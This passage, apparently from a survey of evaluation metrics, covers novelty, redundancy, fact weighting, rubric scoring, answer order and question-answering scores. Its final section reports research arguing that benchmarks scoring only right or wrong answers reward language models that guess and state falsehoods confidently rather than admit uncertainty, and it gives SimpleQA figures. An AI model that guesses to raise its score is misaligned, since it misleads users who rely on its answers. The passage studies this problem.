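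*A Comparative Analysis of Cascade Measures for Novelty and Diversity* (Soboroff, Clarke and colleagues, 2011) examined a family of measures that score each result in relation to the ones above it. On data from TREC's 2009 web search test, these measures rewarded systems that balanced novelty with overall precision, as their designers intended. The paper still recommends reporting other measures alongside them.

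### Users who want more on the same point

Some users want several documents on one point. Sakai (2013), in *Web Search Evaluation with Informational and Navigational Intents*, distinguishes people looking for a particular site, who need only one page, from people gathering information, who may be happy with many relevant pages. Sakai argues that α-nDCG works well for the first group because it discourages further pages on the same intent. But that group may be small. Sakai cites a study of the search engine Dogpile in which over 80% of queries were informational and only about 10% sought a particular site. One of Sakai's measures gives no credit for a second page when the user wants a site, but full credit when the user wants information.

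Sakai adds that even people gathering information want their pages "minus duplicate information", so the disagreement with Clarke and colleagues is partly about the size of a nugget. In the web search test, a nugget was a whole intent, such as interest in the Harry Potter films rather than the books. Two pages about the films might share no facts, yet α-nDCG would discount the second as a repeat. This would happen less often with nuggets as small as those in the AARP key. Clarke and colleagues similarly say of their own measure that a document that repeats a nugget may also contain different information. They also cite a user study by Xu and Yin in which people who sought novelty wanted more on the subtopics that interested them, rather than just anything new.

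Sakai also describes an experiment in which Sanderson and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two result lists they preferred. A simple measure, the share of a query's possible intents that a list covers at least once, predicted their choices as well as more elaborate measures did. The simple measure gives no credit for repeats, so the experiment offers little support for fine-tuning the discount. The elaborate measures matched the workers' preferences especially well on searches for a particular site, but there were only 18 of these searches. Asking people which document adds more to one they have just read would test the discount more directly.

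Repetition within one answer, as in D, needs a different justification. A repeated fact should make a reader more confident only if the second source is independent of the first, so an answer that gives AARP's membership figure twice adds no evidence the second time.

A better reason is that people miss things. Suppose someone hearing an answer read aloud takes in each statement with probability p, independently of the others. On average, they take in 4p facts from A and 4 × (1 − (1 − p)²) from D. If p is 0.5, that is two facts from A and three from D. If p is 0.95, it is 3.8 from A and 3.99 from D, so D takes twice as long for almost no gain. The formula has the same form as the discount in α-nDCG, with the listener's attention in place of the assessor's reliability, so a value of α chosen for one purpose could be quite wrong for the other.

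The same reasoning applies to a warning in a long answer about medication. If a reader has a 30% chance of skimming past any given sentence, repeating the warning once cuts the chance of missing it entirely to 9%, assuming the lapses are independent. They probably aren't, since someone who skims the first warning is more likely to skim the second, so the benefit would be smaller. Missing the warning could still do far more harm than a few seconds of extra reading.

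In teaching, the evidence favors repetition spread over time. Hermann Ebbinghaus reported in 1885, from memory experiments on himself, that repetitions spread over several days worked better than the same number done close together. D repeats everything at once, so it would benefit least from this effect. A tutor that repeated a fact a week later would benefit more, but a scoring rule that treated everything in earlier lessons as known would give that reminder no credit.

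### Facts the reader already knew

At the end of a question series, TREC gave no credit for facts that earlier questions had covered. In a series on the band Nirvana, those questions asked when the band was formed and what its biggest hit was. The rule was a small step towards specifying what the reader already knew, but it assumes that users learn the answer to every question they ask. A user whose system had given the wrong date for the band's formation would still need the right one.

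A more general account is that of Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, which treats a text as a distribution over small units of information. Let s be a fact's share of the summary, d its share of the source document, and k its share of what the reader already knows. Leaving out a constant, and summing over all facts, Peyrard defines three quantities:

- redundancy = Σ s × log₂ s
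- relevance = Σ s × log₂ d
- informativeness = −Σ s × log₂ k

Redundancy is lowest when a summary divides its space evenly among many facts. A summary scores high on relevance when it concentrates on facts prominent in the source, and high on informativeness when it concentrates on facts the reader barely knows. The overall score is relevance plus informativeness minus redundancy. Relevance and informativeness have adjustable weights, which Peyrard sets to 1 in the experiments.

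Suppose an article about AARP makes eight statements. Four give the number of members, two the joining age, one the endorsement income and one the role of volunteers, so the values of d are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. For a newcomer, let k be 1/4 for each fact. For a longtime member, let k be 1/2 for the number of members, 1/4 for the joining age, 1/16 for endorsements and 3/16 for volunteers. Three summaries with two statements each then score as follows:

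| | Members and joining age | Joining age and endorsements | Members, stated twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Relevance | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Informativeness, newcomer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Informativeness, longtime member | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Score, newcomer | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score, longtime member | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The first summary scores best for the newcomer and the second for the longtime member, though the article and the summaries are the same for both. Redundancy and relevance can be calculated from the texts, but informativeness requires values of k, which have to come from a model of the reader. A uniform k, like the newcomer's, makes every summary of the article equally informative and so doesn't affect the ranking. Oddly, for the newcomer, a summary that states the membership figure twice scores higher than one that gives two different facts, because the figure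 is so prominent in the article that its relevance outweighs the redundancy.

The values of k are hard to set. Peyrard's simplest suggestion gives equal shares to everything the reader knows and zero to everything else. Taken literally, this breaks the formula, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and any summary containing an unknown fact would be infinitely informative. Unknown facts therefore need small positive values, whose size affects the ranking. Peyrard also proposes representing a reader's interests by giving low values to the facts that interest them. A low value then stands for both ignorance and interest, although a reader can be ignorant of something and not want to learn it.

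### Fixing what the reader has read

NIST made the reader's knowledge part of a news summarization task. Its *DUC 2007 Update Summary Task* (2007) describes a pilot in which summary writers received about 25 articles on a story in three successive batches. The writers were asked to imagine a reader following the story, perhaps on a mobile device, who was annoyed that most articles repeated things the reader already knew.

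*Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2008) describes the next year's version, which had two batches of ten articles for each of 48 topics. Systems summarized each batch in 100 words, treating the first batch's information as already known when they summarized the second. NIST's human writers wrote four model summaries of each batch for comparison. Their instructions, in NIST's *TAC 2008 Update Summary Task* (2008), describe the reader as an educated adult, native to the United States and aware of current events, who has read every article in the first batch in full, not just the summary of it. New information includes corrections to what the first batch reported.

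This gives a scorer a definite boundary between old and new that is the same for every system. If the reader had seen only the first summary, the boundary would vary because each system writes its own. But the user NIST describes either can't keep up with the news or has been away, and wants to catch up. Such a person is unlikely to have read ten articles in full, and even less likely to remember everything in them. A summary that briefly recalled how the story began might suit that person better than one limited to what was new.

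Peyrard used the 2008 and 2009 versions of this task as a test. For the second batch, k was the frequency of each word in the first batch, and for ordinary summaries it was uniform. The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, to measure agreement with human scores for content:

| | Ordinary summaries | Update summaries |
|---|---|---|
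| Redundancy | 0.098 | 0.096 |
| Relevance | 0.212 | 0.192 |
| Informativeness | 0.091 | 0.086 |
| All three combined | 0.294 | 0.211 |

The combined score did better than each of its parts and every existing method Peyrard tried. But informativeness alone was no more useful for updates, where k described what the reader had read, than for ordinary summaries, where k was just a default. This is probably because words are a crude stand-in for facts. Two articles about a trial share many words even if only the second reports the verdict. Peyrard also advises caution about these results because the choices of k and of words as units were rather arbitrary.

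A chat assistant has a record of what it told the user in the conversation, but much less information about what the user learned elsewhere or forgot. A scorer who counts everything earlier in the conversation as known therefore makes the same assumption NIST made about the ten articles.

### Varied wording in dialogue

A common score for dialogue systems measures something simpler than new content. Early neural chatbots tended to reply "I don't know" to almost anything, and in 2016 Jiwei Li and colleagues introduced a measure of this habit that researchers now call *distinct-n*. In its usual form:

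distinct-n = different n-grams in all the replies ÷ total n-grams in all the replies

If a system answers three questions with "I don't know" each time, it uses nine words, only three of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.33. If it instead answers "I don't know", "no idea" and "can't say", all seven words are different and distinct-1 is 1, but the user still learns nothing. If it answers three questions about trains with "the train leaves at nine", "the train leaves at ten" and "the train leaves at noon", each reply contains a new and useful fact, but only seven of the 15 words are different, so distinct-1 is 0.47.

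The measure also pools replies that may go to different people. A thousand users who each receive the same clear sentence once will not find it repetitive, but distinct-n falls as though one person had read every copy. The assumed user is therefore closer to a developer reading a log than to anyone in the conversations. The ratio also tends to fall as replies get longer, because English text reuses words like "the", so it favors brief replies even when a user would want more detail. It is still useful for catching a system that gives everyone the same empty answer, which was its original purpose.

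### Recognizing a repeated idea

To penalize repeated ideas instead of repeated words, a scorer must recognize an idea when it is reworded. The best recent evidence on how well this works concerns scientific papers. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) tested ten systems that score a paper's novelty against earlier papers on the same subject. They added some of the paper's content to the earlier papers and checked whether its novelty score fell, as it should. This test needs no human ratings because it checks only the direction of the change.

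Four of the systems use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. One of these measures the distance to the nearest earlier paper, and another measures how crowded the paper's neighborhood is. A different kind of system, NovaScore, has a language model break the paper into separate claims and look for each of them in the earlier papers. The table gives the share of papers whose novelty score fell, with an unchanged score counting as a failure:

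| Content added to the earlier papers | Nearest distance | Crowding | NovaScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the paper | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| A paraphrase of the whole paper | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| All its claims word for word, each in a different paper | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| A quarter of its claims, reworded, each in a different paper | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The nearest-distance and crowding systems detect a copy or a full paraphrase almost every time, but they miss many cases where the ideas are reworded and scattered, because no single earlier paper then closely resembles the new one. The other two embedding systems detect only 43% and 52% of exact copies. NovaScore's results depend less on where the claims are, but it misses more than a quarter of exact copies. RAG-Novelty uses a language model to rate a paper's novelty from 1 to 10 after showing it related work. The rating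 falls for only 28% of exact copies, mainly because it often doesn't change.

Language models did much better with a more structured method, OpenNovelty, which writes an assessment that cites the earlier work it relies on. On 100 papers from two fields, it identified every exact copy, at least 96% of the paraphrases and 76% to 78% of the scattered claims, and it raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. This suggests that a scorer could detect most repeated ideas, but at a higher cost, which led Liu and Zhai to limit this test to two fields.

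Another test used 197 cases from real peer review in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming a particular earlier work. Adding that work lowered the nearest-distance system's novelty score in only 25% of cases, because the score changes only if the added work becomes the closest paper. NovaScore's score fell in 24% of cases but rose just as often, so these changes look like noise.

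These figures may not carry over to chat, because replies are far shorter than papers and users know things that appear in no document. But earlier advice that is reworded and spread among a reply's new sentences resembles the scattered claims that most of these systems missed. Recognizing old claims also wouldn't be enough to determine the reply's value. Liu and Zhai observe that assembling known claims into a coherent whole can be a scientific contribution. Similarly, a user who has read five confusing pages about a pension may value an answer that organizes the facts without adding new ones.

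## Emphasis: which facts count most and who decides

Even people who know nothing about a subject want some facts about it more than others. Designers of scoring rules have handled this in four ways: they have given every fact the same weight, let one assessor sort the facts into two classes, counted how many people consider each fact important, or had an expert or a language model set the weights. The choice can change which answer ranks first even when the list of facts stays the same.

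### Equal weights and the vital/okay split

Equal weights spare the designer from deciding which facts matter most, but they still imply a user who values every fact on the list equally. If all nine entries in the AARP key counted equally, answer A, with its four vital facts, would have a recall of 4/9, or 0.44. An answer that mentioned only AARP's shortened name, its volunteers and its endorsement income would have the same recall, since the endorsement income matches two entries. Hardly anyone who asked what AARP is would find that answer as good as A.

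TREC's vital/okay split prevents this tie, but an answer with no vital nuggets then scores zero. Lin and Demner-Fushman found that the median score was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005, meaning that at least half of the submitted runs got no credit on those questions. Zeros were more likely when a question had few vital nuggets, and 13, 17 and 21 questions in those years, respectively, had only one or two. Lin and Demner-Fushman argue that when there is just one, finding it is often a matter of luck, and developers cannot reliably predict which facts an assessor will call vital.

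*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), which applied nugget scoring to pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on, also found the vital-only score too strict when a question had few nuggets. It counted okay nuggets and partial matches as well. This avoids many zero scores, but it restores the assumption that users don't care which of the listed facts an answer contains.

The split between vital and okay nuggets also depends on who makes it. Lin and Demner-Fushman recruited nine more assessors, a mix of graduate students and volunteers from the field, to label NIST's nuggets. They ranked the competing systems by each person's labels and compared the rankings with NIST's. Kendall's tau averaged 0.896 for 2003, 0.920 for 2004 and 0.884 for 2005, close to the 0.9 that researchers usually aim for. But rankings of whole systems hide much of the disagreement about single questions. In the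 2004 set, one assessor's labels gave a median score of zero on 29 questions, and another's did so on 49.

### Importance as popularity

*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes a way for summarization researchers to get weights from several people without asking any of them what is important. Several people each summarize the same articles, and annotators look for facts that recur across the summaries, even if the wording differs. A fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In the paper's example, six people summarized articles about an industrial espionage case. All six wrote that a manager named Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that fact has a weight of 6. Only three gave the date, March 1993, so it has a weight of 3. The method is called a pyramid because a few facts usually have high weights and a great many have a weight of 1.

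The original score compares a summary with the best one possible at its size:

pyramid score = total weight of the summary's facts ÷ highest total weight possible with that number of facts

Suppose four people's summaries yield two facts of weight 4, four facts of weight 3, and many of lower weight. A four-fact summary can total at most 14, by including both facts of weight 4 and any two of weight 3. Six different combinations reach that total, so summaries with different content can earn the top score. A summary with one fact of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one of weight 1 totals 11 and scores 11/14, or 0.79.

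A summary that gives only the two top facts scores 8/8, or 1, because the original score doesn't penalize brevity. Nenkova and colleagues also define a modified score, which divides by the best total for the average number of facts in the human summaries. If that average is four, the two-fact summary scores 8/14, or 0.57. The modified score therefore assumes that users want about as many facts as the writers included. It worked better in NIST's 2005 summarization test, partly because annotators no longer had to count facts absent from all the human summaries.

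Both scores measure a fact's importance by how many writers include it. This assumes that the writers are equally capable and good at summarizing, as Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that the number of writers who include a fact reflects how much it matters to a reader. Suppose nine of ten writers summarizing an article about a drug say what it treats, and two say that it is dangerous in pregnancy. The warning gets less than a quarter of the weight of the main use, though it matters more to a pregnant reader than the rest of the summary does. Writers with a 100-word limit also leave out facts they consider important, either for lack of space or because they assume that readers already know them.

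Counting how many people include a fact is at least more stable than relying on one person's choice. Nenkova and colleagues collected ten summaries for each of three sets of news articles and scored some against the others. When a single summary served as the reference, the same text could score from about 0.3 to almost 0.8, depending on who had written the reference. They then compared pairs of summaries, taking the results from nine references as correct and treating scores within 0.06 of each other as equal. The results were wrong 35% of the time with one reference and 10% of the time with five, and with five the worse summary was never ranked higher.

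They concluded that four or five writers are enough. Teufel and van Halteren had put the number at 20 to 30, but they wanted the ranking to stay nearly the same each time, even among summaries with almost equal scores. Van Halteren and Teufel also found, in 50 summaries of one text, that new facts kept appearing as more people wrote. A handful of writers can therefore settle which facts belong at the top of the pyramid, but the list of facts that at least one person considers worth mentioning may never be complete.

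### Votes on a fixed list

TREC's nuggets came mainly from the competing systems' own output, so the number of answers containing a nugget couldn't serve as a measure of its importance. A fact that many systems found may only have been easy to find. Lin and Demner-Fushman therefore kept NIST's list of nuggets and had assessors vote on which were vital. A nugget's weight is the number of assessors who called it vital, divided by the number of such votes for the most popular nugget on that question. Recall is then the total weight of the nuggets in the answer divided by the total weight of all the nuggets listed for the question.

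For AARP, the ten assessors' votes gave these weights:

| Nugget | NIST's class | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest organization for seniors | Vital | 1.0 |
| Open to people from the age of 50 | Vital | 0.9 |
| More than 30 million members | Vital | 0.8 |
| Largest dues-paying organization | Vital | 0.7 |
| Volunteers do most of the work | Okay | 0.2 |
| Spends heavily on research and education | Okay | 0.1 |
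| Endorsement income (two entries) | Okay | 0.1 each |
| Shortened its name to attract baby boomers | Okay | 0.0 |

The NIST assessor's split matches the votes well here. The weights add up to 3.9, of which the vital facts account for 3.4. Recall for the AARP answers now depends on who set the weights, and for C it also depends on which vital fact is missing:

| Source of weights | A | B | C, without the dues fact | C, without "largest for seniors" |
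|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all nine entries | 0.44 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| NIST's vital nuggets only | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ten assessors' votes | 0.87 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The small weights on okay facts are enough to change the winner. Under the official TREC F-score at beta 3, A scores 1 and B scores 0.968. With the voted weights and the same length allowance, B still scores 0.968 but A falls to 0.883. B could grow to about 2,090 characters, seven times A's length, before its score dropped to A's. Few of the ten assessors called any of these extra facts vital, yet weighting the facts by their pooled votes assumes a user who would read a much longer answer to get them.

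Across whole tests, the pooled weights represented individual assessors better than NIST's did. Average agreement with each assessor's own ranking of the systems was 0.936 for 2003, 0.941 for 2004 and 0.927 for 2005. Some of this increase occurred because each assessor's votes were part of the pool. Adding a second assessor produced a statistically significant gain, but adding more did not. More votes did reduce the number of questions with a median of zero, to 17, 23 and 27 in the three years, so Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend about five assessors.

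The new assessors made snap judgments from the question and the list of nuggets, without seeing any documents or answers. They could not add facts to the list, so a fact that NIST's assessor had overlooked earned no credit, even if many people would have voted for it.

Weights pooled from ten people may also not match the views of any real person. Dang and Lin took up this concern after TREC adopted the voted weights in 2006. They combined the assessors' opinions in several ways, including some that preserved a model of a real user, and found that the resulting evaluations correlated highly with the pooled one. This supports using the pooled weights to judge which system is better on average. It doesn't show that a particular reader would agree with them on a particular question, because disagreements on individual questions can cancel out over many questions.

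### Weighted rubrics

Rubrics raise the same problem in a more general form, because their criteria can cover tone and format as well as facts. The usual score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ weight × verdict

The verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, only one of which is essential. An answer that fails only the essential criterion scores 0.9, while an answer that meets it but fails two minor ones scores 0.8.

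The rubric must give an essential criterion more than half of the total weight to rank every answer that meets it above every answer that doesn't. With four equally essential criteria, each needs more than a fifth, which leaves less than a fifth for everything else. The ten assessors' weights for AARP pass a similar test. An answer with only the four vital facts scores 3.4 of the 3.9 points, while an answer with everything except the dues-paying fact scores 3.2. A designer could instead set the score to zero whenever an essential criterion fails, but that would bring back the zero scores that were a problem for TREC.

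Many rubrics weight all criteria equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives two cases in which equal weighting favors the worse answer. In one, about the capital of France, an incorrect answer with a heading and a friendly closing beats a correct one because several minor criteria together outweigh correctness. In the other, an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative answer whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

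*Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) also gives the points in a long answer different weights because they differ in importance. The difficulty is where to get the weights for thousands of different questions. Experts are expensive, and language models tend to be inconsistent when they have to assign numbers to a whole list at once. Yang and colleagues propose Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), which gives the model a series of simpler choices:

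1. Ask a language model which of two criteria matters more for this question, allowing "neither" as a reply. Ask again with the two in the opposite order.
2. If the model picks the same criterion both times, record it as worth α times the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. Otherwise record the two as equal.
3. Do this for every pair, and calculate the weights that best fit the recorded ratios.
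4. Measure how far the records contradict one another. If they do so too much, have the model compare all the pairs again with its earlier verdicts and reasons in view, and keep the new records if they are more consistent.

The third step uses a method that Thomas Saaty published in 1977. With the ratios arranged in a square table A and the weights in a list w, the weights are the solution of

A × w = λ × w

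for the largest possible number λ. If the ratios fit together perfectly, λ equals the number of criteria, and contradictions push it higher. Take three criteria and an α of 2. If the model ranks correctness above clarity, and both above having a heading, the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and λ is 3.05. The small excess arises because two successive doublings imply that correctness is worth four times as much as a heading, while the direct comparison says twice. If the model instead prefers correctness to clarity, clarity to a heading, and a heading to correctness, all three weights are 1/3 and λ is 3.5.

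Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six collections of response pairs in which a label marks the better response. Every method used the same criteria and the same verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the higher score went to the better response, counting ties as half:

| Collection | Equal weights | Model assigns numbers | Overlap discount | ICW |
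|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

ICW scores highest in every row, 1.3 to 4.2 points above equal weights. These small gains suggest that importance is often not the cause of errors in rubric scoring. The overlap discount, from a method called RRD, ignores importance and reduces the weight of criteria that tend to pass or fail together. It achieves more than half of ICW's average gain, so counting the same merit twice may be a large part of the problem.

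ICW does not deal with that problem directly. When two criteria overlap, the model can give them equal weight, but this doesn't merge them. In the case about longer hours, suppose the rubric has one criterion for benefits, one for drawbacks and three for the recommendation. One answer meets only the first two criteria, and the other meets only the last three. If the model weights all five equally, the answer with the recommendation still wins by three to two. The better answer, which covers benefits and drawbacks, wins only if the model ranks those two criteria higher.

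The choice of α matters for the France case too. If the rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, an α of 2 gives correctness half the weight, and the right and wrong answers tie. With nine style criteria, α would have to exceed 9 for the right answer to score higher, though real rubrics may seldom combine one essential criterion with so many trivial ones. Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each collection, which may make their results look a little better than they should, but they report that accuracy was stable across the values they tried from 2 upward.

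ICW also takes a lot of computation, since a rubric with ten criteria needs 90 comparisons, or 180 if the model has to revise them. Yang and colleagues warn that in fields such as medicine the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance. They report that models trained on ICW scores generally did better than those trained on equally weighted ones. But the weighting model sets the weights from the question alone, so its assumptions about what the user values are the same for everyone who asks that question.

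Some weights are set without regard to what users value. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a criterion less weight when the model judge's verdict on it is uncertain, measured by how far the verdicts agree across six wordings of the criterion. In the paper's example, an anxious person asks how to handle a job interview, and a curt reply beats a warm one by 4/5 to 3/5 because the judge wrongly credits the curt reply with an empathetic tone. Giving that verdict less weight helps here. But judges' verdicts on tone are often uncertain, so the method will tend to give tone less weight even for users who care about it most.

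### Expert weights against a simulated panel

Experts who write rubrics usually set the weights themselves. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) checked 60 such rubrics, half for professional tasks from GDPval and half for technical tasks from Terminal-Bench. They compared each criterion's weight with a panel's view of whether it was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the correlation was negative, meaning that less necessary criteria tended to carry more weight. The average correlation was weak, at 0.195.

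The panel was simulated. For each task, GPT-5.5 wrote five one-line expert profiles from the task's instructions, and these personas cast the votes. For a task on emergency heart care they included an ambulance service's medical director and a cardiologist. The paper's abstract calls them simply "an expert panel". The votes gave each criterion a necessity score:

necessity = (votes for "essential" − 2.5) ÷ 2.5

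A criterion that all five personas call essential scores 1, and one that three call essential scores 0.2. In the 12 rubrics that Aich and colleagues could not compare, every criterion had the same necessity.

The ten negative correlations therefore show that human experts and a language model disagreed, but not which was right. An expert may have weighted the criteria badly, or may have known something about the job that the model did not. Five votes also allow only six levels of necessity, so a slightly negative correlation in a short rubric could be due to chance. Distinguishing these explanations would require a panel of people who do the job.

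Another result from Aich and colleagues depends less on the panel. They calculated the score of an answer that met every criterion except the least-weighted of those most of the panel called essential. The average was 0.95. Essential criteria held 83.5% of the total weight, but there were so many of them that failing one lowered the score only slightly.

Reading the criteria doesn't reveal bad weights either. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to others without changing any wording, 16 of their 17 general measures of rubric quality did not change. The other measure did change, and it was the only one that used the weights in its formula.

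### Factuality scores and the main claim

Equal weighting can also hide a serious error. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of how many planets the solar system has. If an answer wrongly says nine but adds many correct details about the planets, rules such as FActScore still rate it highly, because they report the share of claims that are correct.

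To measure how common this is, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each. They then had it make two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece made false. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the false version changes "Apache" to "Sioux" in the first sentence. They scored all three versions with FActScore and with a version that counts only the claims a model labels as vital to the question. They did the same for nugget recall. The average scores, in percent, for questions with one definite answer were:

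| | Original | Main fact missing | Main fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Recall, vital nuggets only | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

A false main fact lowered FActScore by 6 points, but it lowered precision by 24 points when only vital claims counted. Leaving the fact out changed both precision scores by less than a point, because precision covers only what an answer contains. The omission lowered recall of vital claims by 25 points.

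Wanner and colleagues also tried a stricter test that flags an answer if any vital claim in it is unsupported. It flagged 90% of the answers with a false main fact, but also 45% of the unaltered originals. Some of those originals may have contained real errors, since they came from a model too.

Separating vital claims helped much less with open-ended requests, such as one for a short biography. A false main fact lowered FActScore by 5 points and vital precision by 7. The model labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital, so one error was again a small part of the total. Wanner and colleagues note that nothing establishes whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace. They consider weighting each claim by its rank instead of using classes, but leave open where the weights should come from. They suggest that the weights would have to match users' preferences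 and might differ by topic.

### The order of the facts

Weights determine how much credit an answer gets for its main point, but under most of these rules the credit is the same wherever that point appears. Lin and Demner-Fushman describe a TREC response as "an unordered set of passages". Nenkova and colleagues deliberately leave order out and expect a separate rating of the writing to cover it. A rubric can include a criterion such as "states the answer in the first sentence", but order doesn't otherwise affect the total score.

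The position of a fact can matter to readers as much as its weight. Wanner and colleagues changed the initial answer in the Geronimo example because they expected users to pay most attention to it, although the rest of the sentence still says Apache. They also recalculated FActScore after each claim. On questions with one definite answer, the false versions scored around 60% at first, and their scores rose as correct background details accumulated. Someone who stopped reading after two sentences would have seen a much less accurate answer than the final score indicates.

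A scoring rule can take account of order by giving a fact less credit the later it appears, as some evaluations of search answers have done. In a simple version, credit falls steadily to zero at a limit L, the amount that the user is willing to read:

credit = weight × (1 − characters read by the end of the fact ÷ L), or zero past the limit

With the ten assessors' weights for AARP, and each answer's facts spread evenly over its length, the totals are:

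| Answer | L = 600 characters | L = 300 characters |
|---|---|---|
| A, most important fact first | 2.40 | 1.40 |
| B, vital facts first | 1.62 | 0.66 |
| B, vital facts last | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| C, without the dues fact | 2.12 | 1.54 |

The two versions of B contain the same sentences, so every rule based on unordered facts gives them the same score. Here the version that opens with volunteers, research and endorsements gets less than a fifth of the credit. C also beats A for the first time without any change to the length allowance, because a user who stops reading after 300 characters (about 60 words) gains more from three brief facts than from four longer ones.

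The discount assumes that people read from the top at a steady pace and want the most important fact first. This suits someone checking a fact on a phone better than a student who needs two minor points before the main one makes sense. The discount could also penalize a doctor's letter that prepares a patient before giving a diagnosis.

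## Wrong answers, silence and reliability in question answering

A question with one short answer leaves little room for emphasis or padding. A scorer still has to decide how closely the answer must match the reference, how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and whether being right most of the time is enough.

### Exact match and word overlap

For *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues had crowd workers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages and highlight the answer to each. They scored systems by exact match and word-overlap F1. *Exact match* is the percentage of answers identical to one of the workers' answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Word-overlap F1 uses the same formula as ROUGE-1 F1 and takes the highest score when a question has several reference answers.

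The workers had to select the shortest span that answered the question, so exact match and F1 both assume a user who wants that span and no explanation. One question asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the reference answer is "gravity". The answer "It falls because of gravity" scores 0.33 on F1 and zero on exact match. The wrong answer "wind" would also score zero on exact match.

Even people often fail exact match. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the others', only 77.0% matched exactly, mostly because of differences like "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". F1 is more forgiving and gives this pair 0.67. But it gives the same score to "19 October 1521" when the reference is "19 October 1512", even though only the wrong year would mislead anyone.

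In the original SQuAD, every question had an answer in its passage, so a system lost nothing by guessing. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a second version added more than 50,000 questions that the passages don't answer, and a system gets credit for recognizing them. On answerable questions, declining to answer still scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

### The price of an error

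To separate wrong answers from silence, a scorer can give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. If a system's answer has probability p of being right, then:

expected score of answering = p − c × (1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for silence, when p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c).

| Cost of an error (c) | Answering pays if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
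| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

Suppose a system is 60% sure that AARP was founded in 1958. If a correct answer earns 1 point, its expected score for giving that date is 0.6 with no penalty for errors, 0.2 if an error loses 1 point, and −0.6 if it loses 3. With no penalty, any guess that might be right has a positive expected score.

The assumed user is someone for whom one wrong answer cancels the benefit of c right ones. In terms of what each outcome is worth to that user:

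c = (value of silence − value of a wrong answer) ÷ (value of a right answer − value of silence)

A high c can therefore mean that errors do a lot of harm, as with a drug dose, or that silence does very little harm. Someone who could look up AARP's founding date in ten seconds gains little from a right answer, so even a mildly annoying error is large relative to that gain.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

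Most tests of language models set c, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. It describes two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that says "I don't know" when unsure and one that always guesses. The guessing model gets some answers right and loses nothing for the wrong ones, so it scores higher, and developers who select models by such scores will select it.

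"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a model judge rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. But its instructions put a reply that doesn't help the user at 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors at 5 or 6, so an invented answer could still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

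The same four researchers give a real example in a follow-up article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score if an error costs 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

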